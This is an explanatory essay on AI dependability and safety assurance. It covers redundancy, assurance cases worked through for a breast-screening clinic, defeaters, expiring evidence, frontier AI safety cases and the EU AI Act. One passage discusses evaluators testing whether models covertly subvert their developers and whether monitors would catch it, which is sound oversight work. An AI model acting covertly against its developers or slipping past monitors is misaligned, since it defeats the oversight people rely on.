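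Redundancy works better if the components find different inputs difficult. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of an input for two components built by different methods, then

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both systems, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose a camera system misses half the obstacles in the darkest 1% of scenes, a radar system misses half the obstacles in a different 1%, and neither misses any elsewhere. The two systems never fail together, whereas independent failures would sometimes coincide.

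This favours a different sensor or task over another model trained on similar data. Combining several image classifiers can still help against some faults. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2025) explain in *ReMlX* that ensembles can withstand faulty training data because their members focus on different features of the input. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025) combines several perception models with rejuvenation, the periodic restoration of a component to a clean state. The goal, tested on traffic signs and simulated driving, was to keep a majority of the models healthy despite accidental faults and attacks. Restoring a model can undo damage that occurs during operation, but not mistakes learned in training.

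The case for a simple guard can avoid the independence assumption altogether. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analysed a system in which one component is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. The system can fail only if the AI component fails and the guard contains a fault. Whether the guard contains a fault does not change from one input to the next, so a hard input cannot make it more likely. This gives

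P(system fails) ≤ P(AI component fails) × P(guard contains a fault)

If the network flying the drone tries to leave the airspace once in 10,000 flights, and engineers are justifiably 99.9% confident that the guard is free of faults, the drone will leave it at most once in 10 million flights, provided the guard's sensors and brakes also work. Nobody could justify any real confidence that a guard that recognises pedestrians with a neural network is free of faults. The probability that the guard has a fault is then close to 1, so the formula gives a bound little better than the AI component's own failure rate.

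## Assurance cases, standards and law

Anyone who is 99.9% confident that a guard has no faults should be able to justify that confidence. Engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. If the claim is about safety, they usually call it a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work that makes AI more reliable, but they do not count it as assurance until someone can justify a bound on how often the system will fail.

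A safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", according to a common definition adopted in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021).

### A small case for a breast-screening clinic

Suppose two radiologists at a clinic read every breast X-ray and together find 88% of cancers. The clinic wants to replace one of them with a trained classifier. The top claim of its assurance case might be that the classifier and the remaining radiologist will together find at least 88% of cancers among the clinic's patients. Hawkins and colleagues list the performance of an existing system as one possible source of such a criterion.

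Two subclaims are enough to establish the top claim:

1. The classifier alone finds at least 88% of the cancers.
2. The clinic calls back every woman whom either the classifier or the radiologist flags.

If both are true, the top claim must be true, even if the radiologist finds nothing that the classifier misses. The subclaim about the classifier needs support from three more specific ones, so the clinic has four to back with evidence:

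| Subclaim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier found enough cancers in a test | It flagged 910 of 1,000 images with confirmed cancers | The training data included images of the same women |
| The test images resemble the clinic's own | A comparison of patients' ages, breast density and X-ray machines | The clinic has just bought a machine from another maker |
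| The installed classifier behaves like the tested one | The clinic ran 200 test images through its own system and got the same outputs | The clinic's archive compresses patients' images, but the test images bypassed it |
| The clinic calls back every woman whom either reader flags | A written procedure and a month of records | Radiologists dismiss the classifier's flags because most are false |

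The doubt about dismissed flags is realistic. Suppose 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 10,000 women, it flags about 55 of the 60 with cancer and about 497 without it, so about nine flags in ten are false. A radiologist who notices this may begin to overrule the classifier. If she wrongly overrules one correct flag in ten, the share of cancers for which the classifier guarantees a callback falls from 91% to 82%, and the top claim no longer follows. The case therefore also needs a limit on false flags. Hawkins and colleagues expect the requirements for a cancer-screening model to specify both how often it must flag cancers and how often it may flag women without cancer.

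Engineers call such a doubt a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 report with reusable arguments for systems that contain machine learning, includes templates for defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as records of dismissed flags. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the training data included the same women as the test, the classifier may still find 91% of cancers, but the test is no longer good evidence that it does.

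### What Assurance 2.0 and AMLAS add

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto for a stricter kind of assurance case, requires a documented search for defeaters. Its standard is indefeasibility, which means that a thorough search has left no doubt that would change the conclusion. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), such a case also includes claims, evidence and arguments, along with side claims, which state the extra assumptions an argument needs, and "theories", which are reusable templates for parts of a case.

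Assurance 2.0 also separates deductive steps from inductive ones. In the clinic's case, the step from the two main subclaims to the top claim is deductive, so nobody needs to estimate its strength. The step from a test result to future performance is inductive, and there the method recommends a confirmation measure, a number for how strongly evidence supports a claim. One such measure, associated with the statistician I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true and if it were false:

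log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)]

Suppose a classifier that meets the clinic's claim would pass the test with probability 0.95, and one that does not would pass with probability 0.05. The ratio is 19, so a pass is strong evidence for the claim. The supplier also has a certificate for its data-handling procedures. If the probability of having such a certificate is 0.9 for a classifier that meets the claim and 0.75 for one that does not, the ratio is only 1.2. About 16 independent certificates of this kind would provide as much evidence as one passed test.

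With AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, developers produce the evidence while they build the model. The method has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Developers complete part of the argument at the end of each stage, and may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is bad. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process.

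Much of the work is turning a requirement about the world into one that a model can meet. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing in their correct positions. The corresponding requirement for the model is that each box it draws may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues also want developers to allow for redundancy, human oversight and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) when they set requirements.

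AMLAS covers only the AI component. It explicitly assumes that the requirements it receives from the wider system are correct, which the system's own safety case must prove. AMLAS would help the clinic with the test, the data and the installation, but the clinic would have to show for itself that staff call back every flagged woman. The method focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before use, so it is less useful for language-model agents.

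### Confirmation bias

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash as an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for existing beliefs.

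Critics of assurance cases think the method itself encourages one-sided evidence. The person writing a case usually works for the organisation that wants approval and has to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance. They therefore look for supporting evidence, and everything in the finished document favours that conclusion. If an unsafe system would come with an equally persuasive document, the document is weak evidence of safety.

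*Assurance 2.0* accepts that this is a natural concern. It notes that outside reviewers are a good defence but tend to arrive late, and proposes two others that work throughout development. Authors have to look for defeaters at every step, and someone can write a counter-case, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. At the clinic, a colleague might try to prove that screening will find fewer cancers than before, perhaps by starting with young women, whose denser tissue makes tumours harder to see.

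The reply is only partly convincing, because people can also be selective about doubts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look well tested, and of confidence figures that authors can manipulate to give an illusion of rigour. It proposes recording the reasons for raising or dismissing each doubt so that reviewers can check them. This helps reviewers notice a bad dismissal, but not a doubt that nobody wrote down. *CoDefeater* examines whether language models can suggest such doubts. They may help, but a supplier can ignore their suggestions as easily as a colleague's. Preferably, the people looking for defeaters should have nothing to lose by finding a serious one.

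*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) shows how easily a doubt can be treated as minor. It applies Assurance 2.0 to an earlier safety case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks, which includes the claim that incident monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day. The earlier case had a defeater against the evidence for this claim but did not settle how to handle it. For illustration, the paper assumes that only a minor doubt remains, about how quickly monitoring detects attacks, not whether it does. But the claim specifies detection within one day, so a doubt about speed could be enough to defeat it. The paper also leaves practitioners to decide how much confidence is enough.

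### When evidence expires

An assurance case describes a system as it was when engineers collected the evidence. Pan and colleagues consider evidence valid only while the conditions behind it stay materially the same. They want developers who change a prompt, model, tool or workflow to document the change and retest whatever it affects.

A changed data source can have the same effect. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. A test run before the procedure changed would have marked the same answer correct.

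Different changes affect different evidence. If the clinic's supplier retrains the classifier, the old test result no longer applies. A new X-ray machine does not invalidate that result but makes it less relevant, while new archive software mainly affects the installation check. If the clinic records what each piece of evidence depends on, it can renew only the evidence affected by a change.

Retesting an updated system does not correct what users learned from the previous version. Ferrario and Hatherley use "update opacity" for cases in which an expert cannot explain why a system's current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Suppose a classifier often mistook surgical scars for tumours, so a radiologist learned to discount its flags near scars. An update corrects this, but nobody tells her. She keeps dismissing those flags, which are now usually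 right, and more cancers are missed even though the classifier has improved.

According to Ferrario and Hatherley, the information that users need may not exist, may be out of reach when they need it, or may be too technical to help. A doctor treating an emergency has no time to read release notes, and two hospitals with the same product may run different versions. Reporting every change would overload users, but reporting none would undermine justified reliance. Stopping updates would leave the model less and less suited to its use as conditions change.

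Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for disclosing changes to an AI system, which can differ between groups of users. A supplier might tell radiologists whenever the detection rate changes by more than two percentage points for any group of patients, and tell the clinic's technicians about every software change. The proposal is sensible, but the supplier needs enough data on each patient group to notice such a change. They illustrate the proposal with a medical example, but only a trial could show whether doctors would read and act on the shorter reports.

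### Safety performance indicators

Some evidence becomes outdated even when nobody changes the system, for instance because the clinic starts seeing different patients. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, used to check during operation whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The idea is best known from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Philip Koopman helped to write. A safety performance indicator is tied to a claim, unlike an ordinary performance figure such as the number of X-rays the clinic processes per day. A value beyond the threshold therefore means that part of the argument is probably wrong, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

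The most direct indicator for the clinic is the share of confirmed cancers that the classifier missed. The claim allows 48 misses in 400 cancers, and chance alone would typically change that number by six or seven. Fifty misses would be unremarkable, but 65 would be strong evidence that the claim is false. With 60 cancers a year, the clinic would need almost seven years to collect 400. Some missed cancers are also discovered only when a woman develops symptoms, long after the X-ray.

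The clinic can combine its figures with those of other clinics that use the same version of the classifier. It can also watch quicker, less direct indicators, such as how many flags radiologists dismiss, how many images come from unfamiliar machines, and what share of all images the classifier flags. If that share rises from 5.5% to 8% within a week, the clinic knows that something has changed and can check the assumptions in its assurance case, although it does not know whether the classifier is missing more cancers.

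### Maintainability

For a conventional machine, engineers often measure maintainability by average repair time. Retraining a classifier may take only a day, but the repair is not complete until the clinic has renewed its evidence and the radiologists know what has changed. If the whole process takes eight weeks and the supplier releases a new version every six, the clinic must either skip versions or use one without a valid assurance case.

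Even specialists in certification have paid little attention to maintainability. For example, the white paper by Delseny and colleagues on machine learning in certified systems addresses it only marginally.

Several measures make a model easier to maintain. The clinic can keep the previous version, so that it can return to a system whose evidence is still valid. The supplier can try to preserve behaviour that users rely on, an approach that Ferrario and Hatherley call update compatibility. A simple measure of it is

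compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

If the old classifier found 910 cancers in the test and the new one finds 890 of those and 40 others, its compatibility is 890/910, or 97.8%.

Regulators can also approve some changes in advance. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plan, in which a medical device maker states which changes to expect and how it will test them. This shortens the delay for foreseeable changes but is harder to apply to agents that change themselves by storing memories or new skills. Pan and colleagues would treat every change such an agent retains as a new version and test it again.

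### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. That year, Anthropic published sketches of such arguments. It said that a full case could run to hundreds of pages and that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible. Ideally, the argument would support a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

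Some assurance researchers want to reconsider the foundations of this work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A model that people use for poetry, medical questions and programming has no single context. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that general models have so many uses that their risks are intractable to evaluate without defined operating conditions.

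A training run has a narrower context, because the developer controls the tasks, the computers and what the model can reach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat whatever earns a high score. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

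*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines for AI training safety in detail. Under the guidelines, the technical part of a case should cover alignment training, the isolation of the model and live monitoring. Someone outside the group that wrote the case must then look for weaknesses and write a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. If a new finding might invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause all affected runs. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

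These guidelines contain the main elements of a good assurance case. The dissent is a search for defeaters, the pause is there because evidence can expire, and the alerts resemble safety performance indicators. But most of the guidelines describe practices and controls, which become an argument only when someone states what they are meant to prove. For example, "no agent in this run will reach the internet" is a claim that a dissenter can attack.

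In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is a good suggestion because near misses are much more common than disasters and can reveal a false claim earlier.

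The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. It also said that frontier models should train without live internet access.

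### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's reviews are internal, so outsiders need a way to check them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these four organisations can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished models, source code and training data. He considers the four a good choice but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

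Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developers' intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims depend on one another. A record with no observed attempts is good evidence only if monitors would have noticed any that occurred. Suppose a model made three attempts. If monitors had an independent 90% chance of detecting each one, the chance of missing all three would be 0.1%, but with a 30% chance of detection it would be 34%.

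Readers of Apollo's reports will see less of the evidence than Apollo does. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may explain how these limits affect its conclusions, so readers should at least learn where the evidence has gaps.

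The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had proposed common limits on the capabilities of AI systems, which developers could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it published figures for its own models. Those figures come from the company's internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

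### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or control safety functions in regulated products. Article 15 contains its main requirements for technical dependability. The wording overlaps with the classical attributes but does not follow them:

| Wording or duty in Article 15 | Closest classical idea | What it leaves open |
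|---|---|---|
| "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Correct service, partly reliability and security | What level is appropriate |
| "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" | Reliability, and by implication maintainability | How much variation is acceptable |
| Suppliers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use | Fault forecasting, which is a means and not an attribute | Whether the figure applies to a particular user's conditions |
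| "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Fault tolerance | How much cost or effort "possible" implies |
| "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans" | Fault tolerance, which supports availability and safety | Whether a system needs redundancy at all |
| Systems that continue to learn must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs | Fault avoidance | How much bias may remain |
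| Systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" | Integrity and security | Which attacks a supplier has to anticipate |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses "errors" and "faults" without the distinction that Avizienis and colleagues draw between them. It uses "resilient" to mean able to withstand problems, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby use the word for recovery after a failure. It does not mention availability, although a hospital may depend on a system being ready for use. The general duty to manage risks to health and safety is in Article 9.

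The most important gap in Article 15 is that it sets no failure rate. The clinic's supplier could meet its duty to declare accuracy by stating 91%, but the clinic would still need to know whether 91% was appropriate and whether it applied to its own patients. Under the same article, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually make "appropriate" more definite.

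Before selling a high-risk system, a supplier must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that the supplier must then monitor the system in use. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The rules therefore provide for evidence going out of date, but a classifier retrained within the approved limits can still behave differently enough to mislead a radiologist.

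The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

A major reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. If a supplier follows such a standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the standards in 2025 but fell behind. In October 2025 they released a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, for public comment. The draft covers a supplier's procedures, so even the finished standard will not specify how many cancers a classifier may miss.

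### Technical standards and the NIST framework

Older safety standards assume that engineers can examine a program's instructions. According to Delseny and colleagues, trained models do not fit these standards because their behaviour comes mainly from data and because learning is a statistical process.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can use existing safety standards for Class I. For Class II they need additional methods to show that the technology has the properties they want, and for Class III no known set of methods is sufficient. The report also considers what the AI does, since a model that controls a brake needs more evidence than one that helps to design it. The report offers only guidance, but ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements.

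ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It extends the standards for malfunctions (ISO 26262) and functional insufficiencies (ISO 21448) to trained components, including their data and their behaviour after release. Developers are also expected to present an assurance argument, and for this they can use a method such as AMLAS to organise the evidence.

NIST, the American standards institute, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework applies to all kinds of AI and groups an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. Pan and colleagues consider the framework a useful guide for organisations but insist that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use.

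In 2026, NIST published TEVV-Athlon, an initial public draft on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Pan and colleagues describe its four stages, which the clinic could follow easily. It would state what it needs to know, build a test that reflects its own patients, take the measurements, and then question what the results prove. The last stage resembles a search for defeaters.

Companies already use these documents to show compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relates the company's practices to California's frontier AI law and to the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It also cites the NIST framework and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation.

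### Process, failure rate or argued case

Lawmakers can require developers to follow a process, achieve a measured failure rate or present an argued case. Most existing standards emphasise process. For example, *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a certificate from the French testing laboratory LNE as a quality standard for machine learning processes. Inspectors can check a process before anyone is harmed, and a small company can learn from the required steps what it has to do.

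Careful people can follow every step in a set of process rules and still produce a bad model. Following such rules is better evidence for conventional software, because the steps include close examination of the program itself. Khlaaf also warns against confusing risk management frameworks such as ISO 42001, which help an organisation handle all its risks, with an assessment of what a particular system might do.

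A required failure rate specifies a result, so developers can choose their own methods. Khlaaf objects to applying hardware failure-rate methods to AI. A hardware part wears out or breaks at random, and engineers know roughly how often. Software fails systematically, because its design contains a mistake that only a change of design can remove. She argues that measuring software as though it failed at random will not reveal such mistakes.

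She is right about finding faults, but her argument does not rule out measuring how often they cause failures. Suppose a classifier misses every tumour behind a breast implant. The fault is systematic, but women with implants arrive at the clinic unpredictably, so the classifier still misses a certain proportion of cancers because of it. The clinic needs to know that proportion to decide whether to use the classifier, but could not learn from it alone that implants are the problem. Measuring rates is also impractical for very rare disasters, for the same statistical reasons that apply to aircraft.

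An assurance case can combine both kinds of evidence with an explanation of why they are relevant. It can also support claims about disasters too rare to measure, for instance by relying on a verified guard. But it gives its author much more freedom. If the law requires a case but sets no threshold, each developer can choose a top claim that its system already meets.

The three approaches work better together. For common and measurable harms, a regulator could set the claim and the acceptable rate, then let developers argue that their systems meet both, using records of the development process as part of the evidence. For rare disasters, the regulator would have to rely more on the argument and on independent attempts to defeat it.

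Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits, but a company could release and replace several models between two audits. OpenAI, for example, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began to release GPT-6 Astra. A yearly audit may provide good evidence about a company's procedures, which change slowly, but little about the model people are using by the time the results appear. An audit would be more informative if it also checked whether the company had renewed its evidence after each important change. Auditors would then need enough technical skill to find the weakest step in an assurance case that may be hundreds of pages long.
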